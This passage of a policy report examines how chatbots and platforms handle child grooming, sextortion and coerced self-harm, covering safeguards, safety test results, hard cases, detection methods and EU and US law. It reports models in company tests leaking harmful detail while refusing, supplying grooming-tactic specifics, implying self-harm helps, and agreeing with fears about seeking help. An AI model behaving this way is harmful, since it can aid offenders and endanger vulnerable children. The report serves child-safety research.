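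Companies therefore add other checks. They can give a chatbot hidden instructions on how to handle a subject such as self-harm. Classifiers can score a user's message before the model answers it, and the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), its human experts review a conversation only when a classifier has flagged it. Companies also monitor accounts over time.

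Specialists at Thorn advised Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, on common signs of grooming. Anthropic used their advice to revise its policy, train its models, update its classifiers and design later tests.

A model can also decline only part of a request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, scores responses on "safe completion", meaning that nothing in the response breaks the company's safety policies. A model can pass by leaving out the harmful part and helping with the rest.

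A partial refusal can still give away harmful information. In an election test that Anthropic reported in September 2026, a Claude model repeatedly refused to make a list of invented supporters but described how to make one while refusing. A model could make the same mistake by explaining in detail which grooming message it would not write.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit grooming, sextortion and any other use that supports the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. They also prohibit promoting or facilitating dangerous challenges to minors, and exposing minors to graphic self-harm content. Bans on threats, intimidation and the promotion of self-harm apply whatever the victim's age. An offender who threatens a girl's family to make her injure herself therefore breaks the rules even if no sexual image exists.

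Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* prohibits grooming and sextortion, and bans sexualizing minors "in any context, including fiction or roleplay". Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, content designed to impersonate a minor counts as help with grooming, which would cover a sextortion group abroad that wants help passing as a local teenager.

These rules also apply to other businesses that build products on the companies' models. Anthropic limits its own consumer service to adults, but a business can offer Claude to children through its own product. Anthropic (2026) tells such businesses to add further safeguards. OpenAI trains its model to treat users differently if they are known or predicted to be under 18. The model should not engage in romantic role-play with them, and it should encourage teenagers who seem to need support to turn to a parent, teacher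 or other trusted person.

### What the companies' tests found

Anthropic's September results are for Claude Fable 5.1. The company tested the model with and without the hidden instructions it uses on claude.ai, its consumer website. Neither test included the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for real users.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Without claude.ai's instructions | With them |
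|---|---|---|
| Child safety: harmless answer to a single harmful request | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety: refusal of a single harmless request | 0% | 0.17% |
| Child safety: appropriate throughout a longer conversation | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Self-harm: harmless answer to a single risky request | 99.30% | 100% |
| Self-harm: refusal of a single harmless request | 0% | 0.45% |
| Self-harm: appropriate throughout a longer conversation | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

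The single requests came in seven languages. For the longer conversations, Anthropic's experts described an invented user's personality, aims and tactics, and a second Claude model played that user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The experts designed these users to be difficult, so the 84% pass rate doesn't mean that one in six ordinary conversations about children goes wrong. Each subject has its own marking scheme, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between subjects.

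Within each subject, though, the hidden instructions made a large difference. With them, the same model's self-harm score rose from 60% to 94%. Knowing which model an app uses is therefore not enough to judge how safe the app is for children. Anthropic encourages businesses to write comparable instructions for their own products.

In longer conversations without the website's instructions, the model sometimes made the mistake of giving specific detail about grooming tactics even though it had recognised the risk. Anthropic argues that this would not meaningfully help offenders, because child-protection literature contains the same detail. That defence is reasonable if the model only repeated what the literature says, but it would be weaker if the model had applied the detail to a particular child, which published literature can't do.

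The model sometimes implied that self-harm is an effective way to cope, and sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help, though the same responses otherwise discouraged self-harm and directed users to other people. Anthropic disapproved of these statements and changed the website's instructions before launch, which partly solved the problem. Agreeing with fears about seeking help could be serious for a blackmailed child, because the blackmailer may already have told him that the police will arrest him if he asks for help.

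OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult examples drawn from real use, and turned off its outer safeguards for most of the tests. The tests for users under 18 kept that age group's protections on. In these, the model did better than its predecessor in all six categories: self-harm, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance on the chatbot, eating disorders, and a category that combines age-restricted goods with dangerous challenges. The gains were largest in the last two. These tests cover what a chatbot tells a young user, so they don't measure how well it resists an adult who wants help grooming a minor.

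A newer model is not always safer. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the models it was releasing had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. Both companies have also released new models since September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the Claude models on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, so the scores above may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

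### Weighing the two errors

Some children take these problems to chatbots. *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports the results of Thorn's 2025 survey of Americans aged 9 to 17. Of the 27% who had experienced an online sexual interaction, 15% had confided in a chatbot or asked it for guidance afterwards. Among children who had been bullied or made uncomfortable online, the figure was 7%.

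The 15% is only about 40 children, so "twice as likely" is a rough guide. Thorn also counts sextortion separately from these interactions, so the 15% is not the share of blackmailed children who ask a chatbot. But the finding is plausible. Nearly half of the children who told nobody about an online sexual interaction said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged, and they may worry less about that with a chatbot.

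A refusal could confirm a victim's fear that he is the one who has done something wrong. If a boy finally types out what has happened and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss sexual content involving minors, he may not ask anyone else for help.

A simple calculation compares this error with the opposite one. Suppose a share *p* of the people who send a request mean harm, and that answering one of them adds harm *H* while answering anyone else does good *B*. On average, answering does more good than harm as long as *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* were 99 times as large as *B*, the chatbot should decline once more than one in a hundred askers meant harm.

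Nobody knows these numbers, but the formula clarifies what a decision depends on. *H* is only the uplift, so it is close to zero for anything the FBI already tells the public. Evidence about a person's purpose matters because it changes *p*. A partial answer can greatly reduce *H* while keeping most of *B*, so it is often better than a full answer or a flat refusal.

### Six hard cases

If a father asks what signs would suggest that someone is pressuring his daughter to hurt herself, a chatbot should answer fully. It should list the signs from official warnings, caution that depression can cause several of them, advise him on starting a calm conversation, and tell him where he can report it. It doesn't need to make him prove that he is a parent, because an offender learns almost nothing from a public list. It can leave out examples of offenders' messages, because he can notice a sign such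 as sleeplessness without them. If he then asks how someone could keep a child's parents from noticing, the chatbot should decline and stop treating the earlier question as innocent.

If a 14-year-old writes that someone has a nude picture of him and will post it tonight, the chatbot should tell him that the blackmail is not his fault, that paying rarely ends it, and that he should keep the messages and tell a trusted adult right away. It should refer him to NCMEC's CyberTipline and Take It Down service, and ask directly whether he is thinking about hurting himself. If he is, it should direct him to a crisis line or emergency services before anything else. The chatbot should not ask to see the picture, promise that it will never spread, or help him bargain with the blackmailer.

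He shouldn't have to prove his age or his story to get this help, because an adult who lied about being 14 would gain only safety advice. Offenders pressure some victims to find the next victim, so he may ask for a message that would persuade a classmate to send a picture. The chatbot should decline, because it would hurt the classmate whatever his reasons for asking. It should keep helping him, since the request suggests he is in more danger than he first said.

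Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a chapter in which a stranger grooms a girl and makes her injure herself. The chatbot can write about the girl's loneliness, the mother's slow realisation and the years afterwards, and can summarise how the stranger gains control. It should leave out sexual content about the girl, the method of injury, and any sequence of messages that a reader could copy and send. Anthropic's election tests included a similar request, for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model helped with the scene but withheld the caller's script, on the grounds that the script would work just as well outside the novel.

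A publishing contract would prove that the novelist is writing a novel, but this changes little because offenders could use the messages just as easily once they were in print. Refusing to write them does limit her, since readers may find a manipulator more believable when they hear him speak. A fair compromise is for the chatbot to write a few lines of dialogue that depend on her invented characters and leave the rest to her.

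Proof of identity matters much more when a police trainer wants realistic grooming conversations for a class. On an ordinary account, a chatbot can outline a lesson, explain the official warning signs, and write exercises on preserving evidence or on interviewing a child who says she acted out of love. It should not write long, realistic grooming conversations, because anyone can claim to be a police officer and the chatbot cannot verify the claim.

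The police force can instead prove its identity to the company. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for law enforcement uses, and may grant a partner exceptions that apply only to the approved purpose. The archived Anthropic policy allows contracts that adapt the rules to a government customer's legal powers, if the safeguards are adequate. Either arrangement might give the trainer more realistic material under agreed controls. A small police force may find this slow, and existing training material from a child protection agency will often work just as well.

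In the fifth request, which looks the most innocent, an adult asks for a friendly message to a 13-year-old. Most people who ask for this are probably relatives, coaches or family friends, and a chatbot that treated them all as suspects would be insulting and useless. The chatbot can ask about the occasion, then write something short that the child's parents could read without concern, such as congratulations on a swimming medal. For a coach or teacher, it can suggest including a parent in the conversation.

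The chatbot should decline if the adult wants the message to be secret or romantic, or to sound as though another teenager wrote it. A respectable job is weak evidence of good intentions, as the accusations against the coach in Mesquite show. A specific occasion and a parent who will see the message are better evidence, although the chatbot can't verify those either. Even so, an offender gains very little from one congratulatory note, because he could write it himself.

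Translation is difficult because the text may already be harmful. A mother who finds a threat in Polish on her son's phone urgently needs to know what it means, but an offender may want the same threat translated into Polish so that he can send it. If the purpose is unclear, the chatbot can summarize what the message demands, say that it looks like blackmail and explain where to get help. It should not produce a polished threat in another language. A summary lets the mother act without giving an offender a message to send.

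If she explains that the police have asked for an exact translation, she should give them the original, because they will need their own translator anyway. Chatbots should still translate ordinary greetings. A chatbot could have recognised the London IT worker's sexual instructions to children as abuse, but it could not have recognised the purpose of a harmless hello. Refusing to translate greetings would burden millions of people for almost no gain in safety.

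### Where refusal stops working

All six answers depend partly on context, which a single message may not contain. OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence include conversations that reveal a harmful purpose only when read as a whole. GPT-6 Astra handled these better than earlier models. OpenAI also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. This could catch someone who asks for a friendly message to a child after a week of disturbing questions about that child. It could also treat a worried parent's questions as warning signs, and it can use only activity on OpenAI's own service.

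Offenders can run an open-weight model without any safeguards around it, so the careful answers above protect children mainly from offenders who use a hosted chatbot for convenience or because they lack the skill to run their own. The answers help more reliably when the victim is the one asking, since a frightened child is likely to use whichever chatbot is already on the phone.

The chatbot a blackmailed child turns to may well be a companion, a character designed for friendship or romance. Some companion services are stricter than others. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would forbid the child characters that the Internet Watch Foundation found on one of them. JCOTS concludes that lawmakers gain little by separating companions from general chatbots, because people use both for emotional support and the risks come from technology and design features that both can share. The distinction seems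 equally unhelpful for a blackmailed child, who should get the same advice about blackmail from a homework helper as from a romantic companion.

Some children will use chatbots meant for adults despite age limits. In Thorn's survey, 47% of children said they had used an app, website or platform while under its minimum age. A service that learns a user is 14 has good reason to close the account, but if the child has just described being blackmailed, it should first give them a way to get help.

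### What the law allows companies to test

Companies look for weaknesses through red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. US law makes this difficult for sexual images of children. A tester has to try to make such an image to find out whether an image generator will produce it, and if the attempt succeeds, it creates illegal material. Checking whether a classifier recognises abuse images can also require having some. OpenAI said in a 2025 statement that the law forbids red teaming with this material even when it is simulated.

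OpenAI supports reform and says it has backed New York's Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act. It says the bill would give clear legal protection to responsible reporting, cooperation and work to detect or reduce harmful AI-generated content. There is a good case for such protection if it is limited to supervised testers who must secure and destroy what they produce, because without it, offenders may find the weaknesses first. But a state law can't protect testers from federal prosecution.

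Federal child pornography law restricts text-only testing much less than testing with images, because it covers visual depictions and an invented conversation contains none. Obscenity law can still apply to sexually explicit writing about children, but testers don't need to request any to check whether a model will write a threat, pose as a teenager or encourage self-harm. Companies already run such tests, including Anthropic's simulated conversations about child safety.

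The law on images is therefore a poor excuse for not knowing how chatbots answer blackmailed children. OpenAI's six categories for young users do not include sextortion, and Anthropic combines many kinds of request into one child safety score. A useful test would have a simulated child describe blackmail in the words a child would use, in several languages, sometimes without mentioning self-harm until late in the conversation. Child protection specialists could then judge whether the chatbot's answers would have led the child to an adult in time.

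OpenAI's rules ban "unsolicited safety testing", so a charity may need the company's permission before its staff pose as a 13-year-old victim to see what ChatGPT tells them. The company has good reason for the ban, since an offender could also claim to be testing. But JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots, and the ban makes that harder to fix. OpenAI could keep the ban and still invite child protection charities to run these tests and publish the results.

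## Detecting coercion in conversations

When a chatbot refuses to write a threat, the offender can still write it himself, so a refusal does little for a child he already controls, and someone still has to notice the abuse. The company that runs the chatbot can use software to look for it in the offender's requests, and the company that runs the game, social network or messaging service can do the same with the messages the child receives.

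### What each company sees

An offender may be more open with a chatbot than with anyone else. If he asks for a message that would scare a 13-year-old into obeying, the chatbot's provider can learn his purpose before the child hears from him. But the provider usually can't tell whether he sent the message, who received it or whether the child exists. It sees the child's replies only if he pastes them in, and it sees nothing if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

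Many worrying requests contain no explicit abuse. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 500 such prompts, which contained only early signs of risk. Some were written as if by a child in distress, and others as if by someone trying to exploit a child, for example by impersonating a trusted adult. Depending on the model, between 2% and 58% of the answers were unacceptable. A provider's separate classifiers might catch some of what its model misses. The test also didn't penalize needless refusals, so a low failure rate could partly reflect excessive caution.

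Providers can act on abuse in other companies' apps too. OpenAI notifies an app's developer when it sees a user trying to upload or generate abuse images, and bans the developer if the problem persists.

The service that carries the messages has much more information about the child. It may have the whole conversation, the history of both accounts and earlier complaints about the offender. It doesn't need to determine whether a chatbot wrote a threat, because the threat is just as dangerous either way.

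A service can no longer monitor a conversation once it moves to another app, which often happens after an offender in these networks has made contact. The first service may have a record of only a friendly greeting. The second has messages between two people who already seem to know each other, but no record of how they met.

### The methods

The simplest method is to look for pictures that someone has already confirmed as abuse. A program turns each picture into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of confirmed pictures. OpenAI uses hashes from its own child safety team and from Thorn's library. NCMEC's Take It Down service also uses hashes. The child's device sends NCMEC the hash, and the picture stays on the device. Coffren told the Senate that more than a dozen platforms use the resulting list, but only to scan public and unencrypted parts of their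 services.

Image matching can stop a known picture from spreading, which matters a great deal to the person in it, but it can't detect a new picture that a girl has just taken because someone threatened her.

For new pictures, companies use classifiers that estimate whether an image shows abuse. OpenAI runs a classifier made by Thorn on user uploads but has not included error rates in its description of the system. A classifier built to find sexual images could miss a photograph of a fully dressed child's injury.

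Text classifiers that score messages for coercion need context, since "send it now" may refer to a nude picture or to homework. A classifier that scores each message separately will miss a threat that depends on what the offender said the day before.

Other signals come from an account's behaviour and contacts. An account that messages forty unconnected teenagers in an evening is worth reviewing whatever its messages contain, and so is one that several children have blocked. A chatbot could make offenders' wording less revealing, but they would still have to contact the children. These signals can also have innocent explanations, since a new swimming coach may write to forty teenagers in an evening.

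Finally, a person can read the flagged conversation and decide whether it is abuse. Reviewers can recognise a joke or a school play that a classifier mistook for abuse, but some cases are hard for anyone to judge, and reviewers don't always agree. When a second parent re-rated 30 items from Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' test, the two ratings matched 78% of the time. Those parents were judging chatbot answers rather than real abuse, and trained staff may well be more consistent.

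### How well software detects grooming

*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that decides after each message in a chat whether to raise an alarm. It was trained on chats in which people had labelled individual messages as harmless or risky. Harmless messages included exchanges of personal details. Risky ones came from the later stages of grooming, when the offender brings up sex and eventually seeks physical contact. Training rewarded correct alarms more the sooner they came, penalized premature ones, and rewarded silence throughout an ordinary chat.

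The researchers compared it with a 2021 detector on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary ones, then repeated the test with only 690 of the ordinary chats. An alarm counted as correct only if it came at a risky message.

| | 2021 detector | An and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of grooming detected (recall) | 100% | 98.3% |
| Share of alarms that were correct, all ordinary chats | 4.7% | 47.5% |
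| Share of alarms that were correct, 690 ordinary chats | 18.8% | 81.9% |

This is a big improvement, but the last two rows show how easily a score can mislead. The newer detector's alarms were correct more often in the last row because the researchers had removed about 11,000 ordinary chats that could have set it off, not because the detector had improved.

If any alarm in a grooming chat counts as a success, the results imply that the newer detector caught 68 of the 69 grooming chats and wrongly flagged about 56 (0.5%) of the ordinary ones. That error rate could be higher in real use, where two friends may write to each other for a year and give a detector far more chances to make a mistake. The ordinary chats in the collection averaged only 36 messages because they had been cut at long pauses or changes of topic.

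On average, the alarm came within the first fifth of a grooming chat. These chats averaged 2,050 messages, so a fifth is about 400, but this is only a rough guide because their lengths varied enormously. An alarm after several hundred messages could still prevent months of abuse, though it would be far too late for a boy whose blackmailer makes his first threat within the first hour.

The training data is another weakness. An and colleagues used grooming chats that other researchers had collected by 2011, before today's teenagers were online. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* warns that recent work on prevention (2025) has relied mainly on sting chats, in which an adult poses as the child. Real victims write differently from decoys, so a detector that does well on sting chats may do worse on chats with real children.

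General-purpose language models can also monitor conversations, though the closest recent test was on scams. In *Beyond Detection* (2026), models followed 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones as they unfolded.

| Model | Stepped in during a scam | Stepped in during a legitimate chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 240 | 12 of 60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 of 240 | 1 of 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 of 240 | 19 of 60 |
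| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 240 | 0 of 60 |

GPT-4o caught slightly more scams than GPT-4.1-mini but raised twelve times as many false alarms. Llama was more likely to interrupt a legitimate chat than a scam. All four models are old and newer ones may do better, but 60 legitimate chats are too few to show whether a model is accurate enough for a large platform. Even a model that raised no false alarms in 60 chats could wrongly flag nearly 5% of legitimate chats in wider use.

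### Why sadistic exploitation is harder to detect

Published scores for detectors of sadistic exploitation are hard to find, and there is good reason to doubt that grooming detectors would score as well on it as they do on grooming. A detector trained to flag sexual topics and plans to meet may miss an offender who mentions neither. Such an offender may live in another country, have no wish to meet the victim, and control them by threatening their family.

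If a quarter of offenders are minors, as NCMEC's review suggests, many offenders write much like their victims, and a classifier can learn almost nothing from the small difference in age.

Coded language makes coercion harder to detect. In *Beyond Extremism* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue expects keyword filters to struggle because members of these groups communicate partly through images, in-jokes and a shared visual style. They also use extremist symbols to look frightening, often without holding the beliefs. A list of suspicious words goes out of date quickly, and it will also flag worried friends who look up a term.

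Words about self-harm don't reliably indicate coercion by themselves, since a girl confiding in a friend may use the same words as a girl being coerced. In the chat logs that Coffren gave the Senate, the difference is that several people make demands and set deadlines while one child refuses or pleads. Software might learn to recognise that pattern without knowing any slang. However, someone had already noticed and reported these cases, and less obvious ones may look nothing like them.

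A correctly flagged account may belong to a girl who is herself being coerced. If the service only closes her account, the child she was threatening loses one tormentor, but the girl may still be talking to her own blackmailer on another app, with nobody trying to find her.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Conversations involving this kind of abuse are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service carries 10 million conversations, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 conversations. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flags, or 0.9%, are correct.

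In general, if a share *b* of conversations is abusive, and the classifier flags a share *r* of the abusive ones and *f* of the others, the share of flags that are right is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When coercion is very rare, the share of flagged conversations that actually involve it depends mostly on how the false-flag rate compares with the rate of coercion. Here the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, while only 0.001% of all conversations involve coercion, so false flags outnumber true ones by about 111 to 1. Raising the share of coercive conversations it catches from 90% to 100% would barely help.

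A second check can help a lot. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 100 false ones remain, so 46% of the remaining flags are correct. The service could also use behaviour to decide which conversations to screen first. If it picked out 100,000 higher-risk conversations containing 80 of the abusive ones, the original classifier would do almost as well without a second check.

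| Invented example | Abusive conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90 of 100 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Classifier, then a second check | About 86 of 100 | About 100 | 46% |
| Classifier on 100,000 higher-risk conversations | 72 of 100 | About 100 | 42% |

At five minutes per flag, staff would need about 840 hours to review the flags in the first row and 15 for those in the second. But the second check must not make the same mistakes as the first. If both programs read the same words and the second kept half of the false flags, fewer than 2% of the remaining flags would be right. Information about the accounts or a complaint from the child would be a better second check than another reading of the text.

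A hypothetical service with 10 million conversations would wrongly flag nearly 50,000 of them at the 0.5% error rate in An and colleagues' test.

The harm from a false flag depends on what the service does next. If the service only shows a teenager a short message about where to get help with blackmail, a false flag briefly confuses them, so a low threshold is sensible. The threshold has to be much higher before the service sends someone's name to the police.

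### What platforms do in practice

Most platforms already forbid the conduct. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue compared the rules of ten services in November 2025: X, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Tumblr, Roblox, Discord, Snapchat, SoundCloud and Telegram. All ten banned child abuse images. Eight clearly covered self-harm and six sextortion, while some of the others could apply broader rules. Only Instagram's rules clearly covered hoax emergency calls.

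The institute concludes that the main problem is enforcement, which it calls fragmented and reactive, and that services don't necessarily need new rules. One team may handle abuse images, another violence and another cybercrime, even when a single offender is involved in all three. Banned members often return, and groups keep backup channels. The institute recommends that services coordinate their takedowns and get better at recognising returning users, possibly by identifying their devices. Identifying devices could work, but siblings often share one, and one of them may be the victim.

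The study examined rules but didn't measure how often or how quickly services enforce them. The judgement about enforcement comes from analysts who watch these networks. Technology companies fund the forum that backs the study's publisher. Although the study's criticism of their enforcement is inconvenient for them, they benefit from a finding that no new rules are needed.

Reporting figures are stronger evidence that platforms were missing this abuse. Companies send nearly all reports of child exploitation, but in 2024 they sent only 31% of those about sadistic exploitation, and the public sent the rest. Coffren called it "unacceptable" to rely on children and their families to report it.

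The 31% isn't a detection rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Companies may have reported some of these children under other categories, and their legal duty to report online enticement began only partway through the year. A company's report also doesn't mean that its software found the abuse, since a user may have complained first. Even so, the most likely explanation for the split is that companies failed to notice some of the worst abuse on their services.

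Reporting by companies probably improved in 2025. NCMEC's figures imply about 1,300 reports in 2024, of which roughly 900 came from the public. If the public sent as many in 2025, companies sent about 2,100 of that year's 3,000 reports, raising their share from about 30% to about 70%. This is an estimate, but it fits NCMEC's explanation that better reporting by industry drove most of the increase.

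### Encryption and the EU's scanning rules

End-to-end encryption locks a message on the sender's device and unlocks it only on the recipient's, so the company that carries the message can't read it or scan it with classifiers. The company may still know which accounts are in contact, and a child can report a conversation by sending the company the messages on her screen.

NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, down from 36.2 million in 2023. Much of the drop came from a new way of bundling reports about the same viral material, but Coffren said that reports still fell by about 7 million after accounting for this change. She blamed encryption and reduced reporting by a few platforms, but did not say how much each contributed.

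Scanning private messages in the European Union also needs a legal basis, because EU privacy law protects their confidentiality. Since 2021, a temporary exception had let companies scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse. Talks on extending it broke down on 16 March 2026 (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*), and the exception lapsed on 3 April.

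The gap lasted nearly four months. On 9 July, members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting a new exception, but rejection at that stage required a majority of all members. Parliament instead amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages (European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026)). National governments accepted the change on 23 July, and the exception now runs until 3 April 2028 (CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026)). France agreed reluctantly and called the wording on encryption "very broad" (Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026)).

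The new EU law, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), lets companies look for known and new abuse images and for the sexual solicitation of children, but excludes audio. A person must confirm a new image or suspected solicitation before the company reports it. From early 2027, companies must publish their error rates every year, which may finally give outsiders some figures from real use.

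Two of its conditions fit this subject badly. Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what the messages are about. A language model that reads a whole conversation and explains why it is worrying probably wouldn't qualify. Detection of solicitation must also rely on objective risk factors, and the law's first example is a difference in age, which won't reveal a teenage offender.

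On 2 December 2026, negotiators had not yet agreed on a permanent law, but they planned to finish on 8 December (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). National governments and the European Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants compulsory searches that target particular suspects and require a judge's permission (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, but Reuter reports that a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency would remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow scanning on people's own devices before a message is encrypted.

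The privacy objection is that scanning searches everyone's messages, including those of people who have done nothing wrong, to find a few offenders, and only the company chooses whether to scan. Reuter reports that the bar association wants searches to require concrete suspicion, a named suspect and a judge's approval. In the invented example above, the 10,000 false flags would include couples' arguments, patients' photographs and teenagers' messages to each other, and a stranger might read them.

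Children need privacy too, and a girl whose father abuses her may need to write to a helpline without his knowing. The European Parliament and Council of the EU acknowledge that victims depend on confidential communication. Weaker encryption could also give blackmailers new material. Once every phone contains a scanner, a later government could require it to detect other kinds of content. Researchers argued in 2021 that on-device scanning amounts to bulk interception (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, 2026). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter this month against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, 2026).

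The child-protection case for scanning messages starts with children who can't ask for help because their blackmailers have threatened them. A judge can't order a search of a suspect whom nobody has noticed, and in 2024 the people who noticed sadistic exploitation were mostly children and parents, often after an injury. A company also can't interrupt abuse on its service that it can't see. Scanning may allow a few children to be rescued before permanent injury or death, and they have a right to safety as well as to privacy. For most users, it means that a program checks their messages and nobody ever reads them.

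Scanning only for known images would also favour children whose abuse is already on record over those whose abuse is just beginning. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* reports that at least nine governments want companies to be able to look for new images and grooming too, and that France and Hungary treated grooming as non-negotiable.

There is a good case for detecting grooming on unencrypted services to protect the children in this report, provided that flagged conversations go through a second check and human review before reaching the police. Scanning only for known images would give up much of what could help these children. The case for reading encrypted messages is much weaker, because the published detectors make too many mistakes to justify searching everyone's private conversations. Services can do more with children's own complaints and the behaviour of accounts,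 neither of which requires breaking encryption.

The permanent law might not cover coerced self-harm, whichever side prevails. The options under discussion in late November were scanning for known images, new images and sexual grooming. If an offender forced a girl to injure herself by threatening her family, and neither asked for nor used anything sexual, none of these options would clearly allow a company to scan for his messages.

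## Reporting between companies, hotlines and police

A company that notices a child being coerced can close accounts and keep records, but it can't check on the child or arrest the offender. For police to do that, the company has to pass on what it knows, usually through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The evidence is often split between several companies, and US law gives them a lot of discretion over what to share.

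### What US companies must report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a company to report to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after it obtains "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation of certain federal laws. Those laws cover CSAM, child sex trafficking, and enticement, which means persuading or coercing a minor into illegal sexual activity. The company doesn't have to establish that a crime took place.

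A company has actual knowledge only if it knows the facts, even if a more careful company would have found them. Since companies have no duty to search, one that never looks can stay within the law while abuse continues on its service. There is a constitutional reason not to require searches. If the government ordered companies to search everyone's messages, courts could treat the searches as the government's own, and those normally require a warrant.

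Section 2258A doesn't define actual knowledge or settle whether a classifier's score qualifies. An employee who has read a threat clearly knows about it. A company with thousands of unread flags could argue that it has only suspicions, which gives it a legal incentive to leave them unread.

In May 2024, Congress extended the duty to cover enticement and child sex trafficking through the *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), known as the REPORT Act. The act also requires companies to preserve what they report for a year instead of 90 days, because investigators often reach a case months after the report. The maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones.

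Online platforms sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Trafficking is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years, so most of the increase probably came from companies reporting cases they had previously not disclosed or not looked for.

But the law sets few requirements for what a report must contain. The offender's name, location and messages are included "at the sole discretion of the provider", so a company can meet its duty with a report that is almost useless to police.

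### Coerced self-harm with no sexual element

The law requires companies to report only the offences it lists, all of which are sexual. If an offender threatens a girl's family to make her injure herself, and no sexual image or demand is involved, the company doesn't have to report it, even if an employee has read every message.

Many of these offenders also demand sexual images, which brings the case within the duty to report. But a moderator may see only part of the abuse. In one of the chat logs that Coffren gave the Senate, several offenders threaten a child's family and home, and the part she reproduced contains no sexual demand. A moderator who applied the law literally to those messages could decide that no report was required.

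Companies can still choose to report such cases, and NCMEC accepts these reports. But judging by the trafficking figures, a legal duty can lead to many more.

Two bills in the U.S. Congress would make coercing a child into self-harm a federal crime, but they treat reporting differently. A proposed amendment to the Senate's *James T. Woods Act* would add the new crime to section 2258A's list of offenses that companies must report. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the act unanimously in February 2026.

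The other bill, the *Coercion and Sexual Abuse Free Environment Act* (CSAFE Act; U.S. Congress), would make coercing a minor into self-harm a crime under a new subsection (c) of the enticement law. The reporting duty refers only to subsection (b), so unless Congress also changed that reference, companies that knew of the crime would not have to report it. The House passed the bill unanimously in January, and it was still waiting in the Senate on 28 August, according to *Biggs Urges Senators Kelly and Gallego to Back Bipartisan Bill Combatting Child* (Rossmann, 2026).

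The Senate amendment is better on this point, although companies worried about fines might report teenagers who are only talking about self-harm with friends. The duty would apply to apparent coercion rather than to any discussion of self-harm, but the amendment defines coercion to include humiliation and manipulation, which are hard to recognise from a few messages. NCMEC could reduce this risk by issuing guidance, as it did for enticement after the REPORT Act.

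### A chatbot request with no identified child

Chatbot companies appear to accept that section 2258A applies to them. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for X.AI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, told the Senate that the company was committed to its obligations under the section. It is less clear which conversations those obligations cover. The answers marked "probably" in this table are based on the wording of the law, and a court could disagree.

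| What the chatbot's provider sees | Must it report? |
|---|---|
| A user uploads an abuse image | Yes, even if nobody knows who the child is |
| A user asks for help getting a nude picture from a particular 13-year-old | Probably, as an apparent attempt at enticement or at obtaining CSAM |
| A user asks how to groom children in general | Probably not, as no attempt on a child is apparent |
| A user has a text-only sexual conversation with a chatbot playing a child | Probably not, as it involves no child and no image |
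| A user asks for a threat that would make a particular child injure herself, with nothing sexual | No |

Whether a company must report therefore depends on whether the facts point to one of the listed crimes, even if a name is missing. A general question about grooming usually doesn't, however alarming it is. The law also lets companies report crimes that seem to be planned or imminent, but only if they involve CSAM, so this optional part doesn't cover a plan to make a child hurt herself.

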